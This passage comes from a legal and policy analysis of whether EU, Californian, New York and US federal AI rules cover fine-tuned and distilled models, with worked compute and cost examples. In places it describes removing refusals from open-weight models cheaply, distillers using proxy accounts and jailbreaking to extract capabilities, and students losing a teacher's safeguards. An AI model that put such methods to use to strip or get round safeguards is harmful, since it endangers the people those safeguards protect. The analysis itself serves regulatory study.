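If the derivative is still general-purpose, designating it also requires a provider to take on the duties, and most of those who modify models do not count as providers. The Commission might do better to designate the original model, whose developer is usually easier to find, but this would help only if the original itself met the standard for designation.

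The Commission does not appear to have announced any designations in 2026. In February, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported, citing an internal document, that the Commission had given lower priority to the criteria for designating models. The criteria in Annex XIII remain in force, so the Commission could still designate models, but modifiers and developers have little guidance on how it would weigh the criteria.

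### The rules for high-risk AI systems

The Act's rules for AI systems do not depend on whether the underlying model is general-purpose, so they could in principle cover a narrow specialist model once someone adds an interface and turns it into a product. Apart from bans, the strictest of these rules apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it falls under certain EU product safety laws, such as those on medical devices, or if its intended purpose matches a use listed in Annex III.

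Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas, including education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, so a system is not high-risk just because it works in one of those areas. Most of the uses involve assessing people or making decisions about them, such as when a company ranks job applicants or the police judge the reliability of evidence. The list does not include breaking into computers, even under law enforcement.

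Critical infrastructure looks like the closest listed category for a tool that attacks a power company, but it covers only systems used as safety components. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. An attack tool has the opposite purpose, and it is not a component of the system it attacks. A defensive derivative that shuts down a waterworks' pumps when it detects an intruder could be a safety component, so the defender might have duties that the attacker does not.

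The maker of a system largely determines its intended purpose through instructions, advertising and technical documents. If someone sold a hacking derivative for ranking job applicants, it would be high-risk. Offensive cyber work is not on the list of high-risk uses, so advertising the same model for that purpose would not make it high-risk. The possibility of misuse does not make a system high-risk by itself either.

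The Act also excludes two other kinds of system. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a government's own cyberweapon is exempt. It also exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, subject to the transparency rules or covered by one of the Act's bans, such as the new ban on systems for making sexual images of people without their consent.

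None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Commission must review the Annex III list every year and can amend it, so it might later add some offensive uses. Even then, the duties would mainly affect companies that sell such tools openly, because one duty is to register the system in an EU database.

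## Do US frontier laws reach a fine-tuned model?

The frontier laws in California and New York seldom cover a fine-tuned model. They apply only to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and most of the open-weight models that people modify probably took far less. If the original model exceeds that threshold, California's law most likely imposes duties on a modifier only if the modification alone also exceeds it. On a broader reading, the original model's compute counts toward the modifier's total, so a hobbyist or a retailer could become a "frontier developer" with a few hours of fine-tuning. California officials have not said which reading they accept.

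### California's definitions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) identifies the people it regulates by the models they have trained. It defines a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

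A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the definition of a frontier model requires. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

Someone who trains a general model to do nothing but break into computers might argue that the result is not a foundation model, because they designed it for one kind of output. This argument is stronger in California than in the EU, where the definition depends on what a model can do, not on what its maker intended. It is still weak for most derivatives, because nearly all of their training used broad data and they can usually still do many other things. SB 53 does not specify whether the original developer's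 design or the modifier's counts.

### Whose compute counts

When someone fine-tunes another company's model, the definitions allow two readings. On the inherited-compute reading, the modifier is a frontier developer if

compute of the original + compute of the modification > 10^26 operations

On the own-compute reading, the modifier is a frontier developer only if

compute of the modification > 10^26 operations

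The definition of a frontier model supports counting the base model's training compute toward a fine-tuned model's total. It includes compute from the original training run and later changes, and it doesn't require the same developer to have trained the "preceding" model. The Future of Privacy Forum also describes the count as cumulative. Some companies may already follow this reading as a precaution, since JD Supra's compliance guide *California SB 53* advises them to list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and to estimate the cumulative compute.

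But that definition only determines which models count. A frontier developer must also have used the compute, or intend to use it, and someone who downloads a model's weights did not use the compute that produced them. If the original developer's compute counted, this condition would add little, because almost anyone who had trained a frontier model would already meet it. Courts usually prefer a reading that gives every phrase some effect. Someone who thinks the original developer's compute counts could reply that the condition still has an effect, because "intends to use" covers developers who have started a training run but not finished it.

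Other parts of the law favour the own-compute reading. The California Legislature said in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also told the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier developer so that the definition applies to those "who are themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A company that adjusts a downloaded model is not at the frontier in that sense. Courts must interpret the law liberally to serve its purposes. Those purposes include alerting the public to serious risks and sparing smaller companies, so this rule gives little support to either reading.

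The own-compute reading is therefore stronger, though it can leave a frontier model without any frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 1.1 × 10^25. The total is 1.01 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model, but neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. On the inherited-compute reading, only the second company would be a frontier developer, even though the first did about 90% of the training.

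### A hobbyist, a start-up and a retailer

The choice of reading matters most when the original model is already above the threshold. For example, training on 40 trillion tokens an open-weight model that uses 500 billion parameters for each token would take 6 × 500 billion × 40 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^26, operations.

Three parties modify the model. A hobbyist removes its refusals by fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens. A start-up with $15 million in revenue trains it on 20 billion tokens of security data so that it can find and exploit software flaws. A retailer with $20 billion in revenue trains it on a billion tokens of customer conversations. The costs in the table assume that chips run at half their peak speed and rent for $2 an hour.

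| Modifier | Operations added | Chip cost (estimate) | Inherited-compute reading | Own-compute reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 3 × 10^19 | $34 | Frontier developer | No duties |
| Start-up | 6 × 10^22 | $67,000 | Frontier developer | No duties |
| Retailer | 3 × 10^21 | $3,400 | Large frontier developer | No duties |

If the laws count only the compute a developer uses itself, none of the three comes close to the threshold. The start-up would need about 1,700 times as much compute, at a cost of roughly $112 million, before it had any duties under them.

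Under the inherited-compute reading, all three have duties, but the heaviest fall on the retailer, whose model is the least dangerous. It would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, assess its customer-service assistant under that framework and publish a summary of the results. It would also have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of the model. Each violation could cost it up to $1 million.

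The hobbyist and the start-up would have far fewer duties. Before releasing the model, each would have to publish a website address, a way to contact them, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. They would also have to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They would not have to test the model for dangerous skills, and the state could not fine them for ignoring these duties, because SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

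SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk narrows the duties further. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Expert-level help from a model counts if it is for biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a hacker used the start-up's model to break into a hospital and directed it throughout, the attack would probably fall outside the definition, however much harm it caused.

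### A proposal for a middle path

Lawyers noticed the problem before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) concluded that the law seems to count the original model's compute toward its threshold. But Curl noted that Alibaba had not disclosed how much compute it used to train its Qwen models, so neither a company building on Qwen nor a regulator could be sure whether the total exceeded the threshold. Curl also pointed out that SB 53 has no fallback figure for this situation, although the European Commission does.

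The other difficulty is that the law could cover companies that nobody meant to regulate. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively and might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning it for customer service. This would require a Qwen model trained with far more compute than the one used in the s1 experiment. Training that model took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly 1/29 of the threshold.

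Curl also saw a danger in ignoring the compute used to train the original model. Companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could then fine-tune open-weight models and offer capabilities close to the frontier with little oversight. He proposed a compromise that would count cumulative compute but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. That definition would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb.

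The proposal would work well for the retailer, but less well for makers of dangerous specialist models. The hobbyist has no business and so would have no duties. The start-up might be covered, since AI development is its main business, but at its size it would owe only the light duties and face no penalty for neglecting them. Curl was mainly concerned with commercial companies that could use open models to avoid the law, and the proposal suits that concern better than the problem of cheap, harmful modifications.

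Changing the definition would also need new legislation. SB 53 lets the Department of Technology only recommend changes to the Legislature, though Curl described the department as able to update the definition itself.

### What California officials have done since

An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust definitions by regulation. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly, lawmakers removed that power in response to opponents. They also stopped covering foundation models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

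The Legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". A cheap derivative made by a start-up closely fits that description, so the finding is evidence that lawmakers did not think the existing definitions already covered such models.

The California Department of Technology must send its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, which invited public comments until 1 June 2026, only repeats the statutory wording and doesn't explain whether someone who modifies a model must count the compute used to train the original. As of August, the State of California's list of reports that agencies owe the Legislature showed nothing filed under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business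 and Professions Code*.

Under SB 53, the department must consider whether developers can find out early if they have duties, ideally before training begins, and whether the test is simple and open to outside checking. An own-compute rule does well on early notice and simplicity, because modifiers know how much compute they plan to use. A cumulative rule does badly whenever the original developer keeps its compute figures private. Outsiders would struggle to verify the figures under either rule.

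*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also treats the scope of SB 53 as unsettled. It lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces as it puts the law into practice.

California may make a larger change. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, an announcement by the Governor on 18 November 2026, presents recommendations that all AI companies follow baseline standards and undergo independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. The headline recommendations do not mention fine-tuned models. If "all AI companies" included those that only modify models, the start-up would need independent testing whichever way the state counted compute, but the retailer might need it too.

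### New York

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It classifies models and assigns duties in much the same way as California's law, so the hobbyist, the start-up and the retailer would probably have the same status in both states. Curl had already predicted that New York's attorney general would face the same questions of interpretation, because both states define frontier models by compute.

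The amendments made the choice between the readings more important. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes an earlier version, in which a large developer was someone who had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. A retailer that spent $3,400 on fine-tuning a free model could not have met that test on any plausible reading. The amended law replaces the spending threshold with revenue above $500 million, which a large retailer exceeds before it trains anything. If New York counted inherited compute, nothing else in these definitions would keep the retailer out of the group with the heaviest duties.

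Illinois also has a frontier law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with California's and New York's laws as legislation based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The fine-tuning rule that California rejected

In 2024 California's Legislature passed SB 1047, which had an explicit rule for fine-tuning, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to a California Assembly analysis, a "covered model" under the bill was either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or a model made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model.

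SB 1047 also made someone responsible for every fine-tuned version of a covered model. According to the blogger thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, that was the fine-tuner if the fine-tuning cost $10 million or more, and the original developer if it cost less. On the own-compute reading, SB 53 does not cover the modifier and does not expressly make anyone else responsible for the result.

At the efficiency and price assumed above, reaching SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would take about 17 million hours on H100 chips and cost about $34 million. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals reportedly cost $1,200. The bill would therefore have left almost all responsibility for cheap modifications with the original developers, including those that had published their weights and could no longer control them.

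For an original model trained with exactly 10^26 operations, the threshold was 30% of the original compute, close to the European Commission's one-third test. But the threshold was a fixed number, so for a model trained with 10^27 operations it would have been only 3%.

Lawmakers did not expect these numbers to last. A later version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* required a state agency to issue regulations updating the definition of a covered model every year, starting by January 2027. SB 53 calls for yearly recommendations instead, so the Legislature has to pass any new definition.

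### The federal bills

Two federal texts from 2026 borrow much of California's vocabulary but treat modifiers differently. Neither appears to have become law, since Newsom was still criticizing the federal government in his 18 November announcement for failing to create any meaningful oversight of AI.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft dated 2 June that names Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan as sponsors. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The count includes a model's original training run and any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification that the developer "applies to such model". The draft omits California's reference to a "preceding" model.

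This wording makes it hard to hold an outside modifier responsible. The draft defines an AI model as a particular set of weights. Read literally, that makes the retailer's fine-tuned version a new model, and the training run that counts is then most naturally the retailer's own. If the fine-tuned version is still the original model, its developer is the company that first trained it, and the retailer's changes do not count. Either way, the retailer is probably not a frontier developer.

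Under the draft, a developer also counts as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year. The hobbyist and the start-up would therefore have no duties under it, even if all the compute used to train the original model counted as theirs. One section is titled "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development", which suggests that the draft would also displace at least some state rules.

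By the following month the wording had moved closer to California's. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) again counts modifications that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". The text is dated 22 July, lists Obernolte as sponsor and leaves the bill number blank. California requires that the developer itself has used, or intends to use, the required compute, but this bill refers only to an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold. That wording supports inheritance more than SB 53 does.

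However, a large frontier developer under this bill must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million in revenue over the previous 36 months. Spending on fine-tuning and modification counts towards the $1 billion. The retailer's $3,400 would not make it a large developer, but a company that spent heavily on turning other people's models into its own products could become one. This threshold achieves much of what Curl wanted from the middle path, and it replaces the vague idea of a substantial AI business with a figure that accountants can check.

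The bill requires only large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit of their compliance with it. A spending threshold this high exempts ordinary businesses, but also nearly everyone who might make a cheap model specialized for hacking.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks more broadly than California's. It adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons for which a model's help is enough to meet the definition's conduct requirement, provided that the help is not publicly available. A model that helped a human attacker build a cyber weapon could therefore pose a catastrophic risk without acting on its own, although the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion would still apply.

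The bill's use of "substantial modification" is confusing. It includes these modifications in the compute count, alongside fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but defines them as significant changes in how a developer deploys a model. Its examples are releasing the weights, adding a feature and enabling a new fine-tuning capability, none of which has to involve training. A new Commerce Department official would have 180 days after the bill became law to set criteria, which could clear this up.

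The bill would let the same official raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even if models trained with less compute turned out to be dangerous.

### Originals below the threshold

If the original model's training compute is well below the threshold, a small modification cannot bring the total above it, so the modifier has no duties under either reading of SB 53.

The open models for which figures are available are far below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took at most about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, or 1/27 of the threshold. Even if the original model's training compute counts toward the modifier's total, a developer modifying gpt-oss-120b would have to add about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $100 million, to become a frontier developer.

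Even a very large modification can leave a model below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Cursor reportedly did 85% of the training behind its coding model Composer 2.5, and the other 15% was Moonshot's training of Kimi K2.5. For the total to exceed 10^26, Moonshot would have had to train Kimi K2.5 on about 78 trillion tokens, more than twice the largest figure among the European Commission's examples. Composer 2.5 is therefore probably not a frontier model under California law, although Cursor appears to have exceeded the Commission's one-third threshold for modifications many times over.

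California could lower its threshold, since SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to recommend a definition that covers models at the frontier. A threshold of 10^25 operations would probably cover more open-weight models, so the state would have to decide whether companies that modify a model must count the compute used to train the original. If they must, every company that fine-tuned one of those models could become a frontier developer, even a retailer that did so to improve its customer service. If they count only their own compute, the law might still reach Cursor, whose share of Composer 2.5 comes to about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, assuming that Moonshot trained the underlying model, Kimi K2.5, on 15 trillion tokens.

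## How do these laws count a distilled model?

The EU counts the computation used to train a distilled model, but not the computation used to train the model it learned from. California's SB 53 does not mention distillation, and New York has repealed its only clause that did. A distilled model can therefore gain much of a frontier model's skill while the law treats it as a small model with a little extra training. Federal officials pay more attention to distillation, but mainly because they see it as theft from American companies.

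### Which model has the distiller modified?

The Commission's one-third test applies to people who "modify a general-purpose AI model". Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it is clear which model has been modified. A distiller only collects the teacher's answers and leaves its weights unchanged, so distillation does not modify the teacher in any ordinary sense.

The distiller may have modified the student, however. Many distillers start from an existing open-weight model, as DeepSeek did when it trained Qwen and Llama models on answers from R1. That starting model is the "original" for the one-third test. If the distiller trains a student from scratch, there is no original model, and the distiller is the developer of a new one.

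This can put duties on the wrong person. Training a 3-billion-parameter student from scratch on 6 trillion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model. Its maker has a provider's duties after placing it on the EU market. Someone else could distil the same teacher into an 8-billion-parameter model that another company had already trained on 15 trillion tokens. That student would probably be more capable, but the person who distilled it would have no duties unless the extra training used more than a third of the original training compute.

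A regulator could argue that the teacher is the original model, because the new skill comes from it. The threshold would then be a third of the teacher's training compute, which is far more than distillers normally use, so it would be even easier to stay under.

### The EU's counting rules

In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission lists "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation" among the things a provider can leave out when counting a model's training compute. It gives no reason, but a developer who distills a closed model often cannot find out how much compute was used to train that model.

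The computation used to generate the teacher's answers counts towards the student's cumulative total if the answers are not publicly accessible, even when the distiller discards some of them. It does not count if the answers are public, because the Commission thinks such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. A distiller can therefore lower the total by publishing the answers or by using a set that someone else has published. This is a bad incentive in a hazardous field, since other people could use the published answers to make the same specialist model.

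The provider also has to count the computation used to produce any weights the student starts from. These weights usually come from a separate base model, but a developer can also make a student by removing parts of the teacher and training what remains on the teacher's answers. That student starts from some of the teacher's weights, so this rule includes the teacher's training, while the other rule excludes it.

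The Commission does not explain which rule prevails, but counting the teacher's training makes more sense. The exclusion also applies when a model learns from its own earlier answers. In that case, it presumably means that the provider need not double-count the training that produced the model's own weights, since it can hardly mean that the provider may ignore that training.

### A worked example

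Suppose a company wants a small model that finds software flaws. It starts from an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, which another developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. That took 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The company then trains it on 100 billion tokens of private answers from a teacher that uses 100 billion parameters for each token:

updates to the student = 6 × 8 billion × 100 billion = 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP

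generation by the teacher = 2 × 100 billion × 100 billion = 2 × 10^22 FLOP

Generation takes fewer operations per parameter than updating the student, but it uses about four times as much computation because the teacher is much larger.

The last row of the table assumes that the teacher's developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens.

| What the company counts | FLOP | Share of the student's original training |
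|---|---|---|
| Updates only | 4.8 × 10^21 | 0.7% |
| Updates and generation | 2.5 × 10^22 | 3.4% |
| Updates and generation, keeping one answer in ten | 2.0 × 10^23 | 28% |
| One-third line | 2.4 × 10^23 | 33% |
| The teacher's own training (excluded) | 1.2 × 10^25 | About 1,700% |

The right figure for the one-third test is probably 0.7%. When the original model is not a systemic-risk model, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. It mentions synthetic data only in its explanation of cumulative compute. Under that wider definition, which includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, the company would exceed one third if it kept only one in twelve of the generated answers.

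The Commission presumes that the student poses systemic risk if its cumulative compute exceeds the threshold. The student's total is about 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a thirteenth of the threshold, because the teacher's training isn't counted. If it were, the total would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the student would be presumed to pose systemic risk.

With a closed teacher, the company might not be able to work out the generation figure, because developers rarely disclose how many parameters their closed models use for each token. Updates and generation would come to 2% of the original training if the teacher used 50 billion, and 12% if it used 400 billion. The Commission expects estimates to be accurate to within 30%, which is hard to achieve by guessing, but every figure in this range is well below a third.

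### Students made by the teacher's own developer

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer's later work on a model counts as part of that model. This rule seems to cover distillation, which the guidelines list among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. So if the developer of a systemic-risk model distils it into a smaller version, that version is probably part of the same model. If it is, the developer has to include it in its continuous assessment of systemic risk, even if a contractor did the distilling.

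This is less certain if the developer first gives the student its own large pre-training run, because the Commission treats such a run as the start of a model's lifecycle. An outsider who trains an equally capable student on the same teacher's answers has a separate model, and usually has no duty to assess its risks.

### The clause New York removed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The text she signed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million.

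The $5 million minimum exempted nearly every distiller. Only the cost of the final training run counted toward it, calculated at average US cloud prices. At $2 an hour, $5 million buys 2.5 million hours on H100 chips, more than OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. Training the student in the example above would take about 2,700 hours and cost about $5,400.

The law also defined distillation narrowly, as supervised learning that produced a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one. A model that matched the larger one only at hacking might not have qualified. The larger model also had to meet the compute and cost thresholds itself, which excluded models distilled from other distilled models. The law's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models.

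The clause could have covered a large laboratory's smaller versions of its own models, but almost no one who distilled another developer's model. *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a January assessment by the law firm Burgher Gray, still called it a "knowledge distillation trap". The firm also noted that New York had no practical way to enforce the law against a foreign developer without a US presence, which would include many of the companies that federal officials accuse of distillation.

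Secondary accounts conflict on whether the RAISE Act's clause on distilled models survived the 2026 amendment. The National Law Review still lists distilled models as covered, in an account that also describes the oversight office that came with the amendment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law follows California's law in which models it covers.

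The bill's text confirms MultiState's account. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), numbered S8828 in the Senate and A9449 in the Assembly, repeals and replaces the article that contained the clause. The new definition of a frontier model matches California's and has no separate category for distilled models. The list of definitions no longer includes distillation.

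LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* records that the amendment became law on 27 March 2026. Alston & Bird had given 19 March as the date the original law would take effect, so the distillation clause may technically have been in force for eight days.

Under the new text, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". This duty probably would not apply to a small distilled model, even if the developer marketed it as a version of its main model, because the distilled model has its own weights and may have taken far less than 10^26 operations to train.

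### Should the teacher's compute count?

Neither California's law nor New York's final text specifies whether generating a teacher's answers counts as training the student. This question doesn't matter for the 8-billion-parameter student, because its original training, the updates and the generation together total less than 1/130 of the 10^26 threshold.

If a law added the teacher's training compute to the student's, any general-purpose student of a model above the threshold would also be a frontier model. The argument for adding it is that the student's skills depend on that compute, even if the distiller did not pay for it.

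The main objection is that nobody can reliably trace that computation. Comparing the two models' weights often doesn't help, and distillers can hide where their data came from. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describe companies that spread their requests across several providers and buy access through a grey market of "transfer stations".

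The problem grows when other companies build on the student. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a November report with the House select committee on China, warned that someone can download a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Cursor's Composer 2 may be an example. The security agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Cursor built Composer 2 on a later version, Kimi K2.5. If the allegation is right and Kimi K2.5 inherited what its predecessor learned, Cursor might have to add GPT-4o's training compute to its own total. It could do so only if it knew what Moonshot had done and OpenAI disclosed the figure.

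It is also unclear how much of the teacher's compute should count. If all of it did, the s1 researchers, who trained their student for 26 minutes, would have to add all the compute Google used to train the teacher. The public web also contains more and more AI-written text, so a developer that trains on web pages may be unintentionally distilling many teachers. A minimum like New York's $5 million would exclude small experiments, but also cheap, dangerous specialist models.

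California would probably have to change its definition of a frontier developer as well. On the stronger reading of SB 53, developers have duties only if they used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations themselves. Counting the teacher's compute could therefore make the student a frontier model without imposing any duties on its developer.

### The federal response

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum on distillation, known as NSTM-4, on 23 April 2026. It alleges that foreign entities, mostly in China, use networks of proxy accounts and jailbreaking techniques to extract capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The Next Web reported that the memorandum commits the government to sharing intelligence with US companies and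 exploring ways to hold the distillers accountable. It is a policy statement and creates no duties for the maker of a distilled model. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank IAPS, argues that the government should add specific accountability mechanisms and address the distillers' access to advanced chips.

Congress had started work on penalties a week earlier. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to develop or improve another model. To meet the definition, the distiller must also have bypassed access controls, used fraudulent or unauthorized credentials, or broken terms of service that forbid training on the model's outputs. Officials could infer the distiller's purpose from the number and pattern of requests,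 coordination between accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule.

As introduced, the bill protects only closed models with American owners and targets only foreign entities. A foreign company that carries out an extraction attack counts as an "entity of concern" wherever it is based. Offenders would face export controls and sanctions, according to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The office expects the penalties to affect very few additional people and companies.

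The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The bill had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. In October, lawmakers from both parties introduced a more modest bill that would have NIST, the government's standards institute, develop guidance on countering distillation, according to Johnson (2026) in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

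The security agencies' September advisory alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies recommend that US companies look for suspicious accounts, share intelligence and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. These are recommendations to the owners of teacher models, and they don't require the maker of a student model to test it.

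The government could also put distillers on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies named on it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that the government had not listed any company for distillation by mid-October. Listing would not necessarily stop a company from releasing dangerous models. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Z.ai, which released GLM-5.3 in August, is on the list.

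The table compares how the laws and the House bill would treat four distilled models. In the first three cases, the distiller starts from the 8-billion-parameter model in the worked example and uses a closed American model as the teacher, breaking its terms of service.

| Case | EU | California, and New York from 2027 | New York's December 2025 text | H.R. 8283 as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
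| American start-up makes a hacking specialist | Not a provider | No duties | No duties | Not covered |
| Chinese company makes a hacking specialist | Not a provider | No duties | No duties | Export controls and sanctions |
| Chinese company makes a translation model | Not a provider | No duties | No duties | Export controls and sanctions |
| Large American laboratory distils its own frontier model for $10 million | Probably part of the teacher, with the same duties | Student probably not a frontier model | Student covered if its capabilities are similar | Not covered |

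H.R. 8283 treats the Chinese hacking and translation models alike, because its penalties depend on who took the answers and whether they had permission.

### Ordinary research or theft?

Distillation is a standard technique. The federal security agencies call it "legitimate and useful", and H.R. 8283 excludes any training that the teacher model's owner permits. The disagreement is over what should make distillation illegal.

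Under the House bill, breaking a company's terms of service can be enough. The Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) describes concerns that these terms are private contracts, which differ between companies and can change often. It sets out a narrower definition that would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. It also warns that a planned public list of offenders could rest on AI companies' own accusations, and recommends publishing a summary of the evidence for each one. Both changes would better protect ordinary researchers, but the narrower definition would not cover a distiller who used a genuine account to make a hacking tool.

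Ownership is also disputed. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports the national security concerns but calls questions about who ultimately owns the data in AI systems "fraught".

The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot used for distillation. OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-20b for anyone to download. H.R. 8283 would not cover distilling that model, because the bill protects only closed models.

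### What happens to the teacher's safeguards

The White House memorandum does raise a safety concern. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, quotes its warning that distillation lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models". "Strip" accurately describes removing refusals from an open-weight model, but it is less accurate for distillation, because the student never had the teacher's safeguards.

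Some of those safeguards, such as filters that check users' requests, are separate programs on the developer's servers, so a distiller who collects the teacher's answers does not copy the filters. The student can learn to refuse dangerous requests if its training data includes refusals, but a distiller who wants a capable model has little reason to keep refusals in the data. The student can therefore end up with weaker safeguards than its teacher even if nobody set out to make it dangerous.

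Whether H.R. 8283 treats a distillation as an attack does not depend on what the student can do or whether it refuses dangerous requests. A foreign company that distilled a model without the owner's permission could face sanctions even if it carefully trained the student to refuse, while a company with permission would not, even if it left out every refusal.

The House Homeland Security Committee links Chinese models to real attacks, citing public reports that someone used a Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026. The agencies accuse DeepSeek of distilling American models, but that does not show that the attacker relied on skills learned from the American models, or that stronger safeguards would have prevented the break-ins.

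## What must the original developer do about later modifications?

In the EU, the developer of a systemic-risk model probably has to consider before release what other people could turn the model into. A voluntary code of practice describes how to do this, including by fine-tuning the model as an attacker would. California and New York are less specific and mostly let large developers write their own rules. If the original model is below the compute thresholds, its developer usually has no duty to test it for dangerous skills, and neither does someone who makes a small change to it.

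### Which modifications a developer should expect

When a modification to a systemic-risk model exceeds the one-third threshold, the European Commission makes the modifier responsible for the model's risks, partly because the original developer "cannot reasonably foresee" the effects of such a large change. This suggests that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller changes, at least in outline, and should include them in its own risk assessment.

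The Act's definition of systemic risk supports that inference, because it includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health and security. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of models with their refusals removed, so a developer that publishes weights can expect someone to remove its model's refusals too.

This would require the developer to work out before release what modified versions could do, but not to test every derivative that appears. The Commission counts later work as part of the original model only if the developer does that work or has someone do it on its behalf.

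Even that is a large task, because for a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP it would include every modification of up to 10^25 FLOP. That much compute takes about 5.6 million hours on H100 chips at half of peak speed. At $2 an hour, it costs about $11 million, more than OpenAI's imagined attacker had to spend. Nobody could test every modification possible on that budget, so a developer can only test the most likely and most dangerous ones and leave a margin for the rest.

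### What the Code of Practice requires

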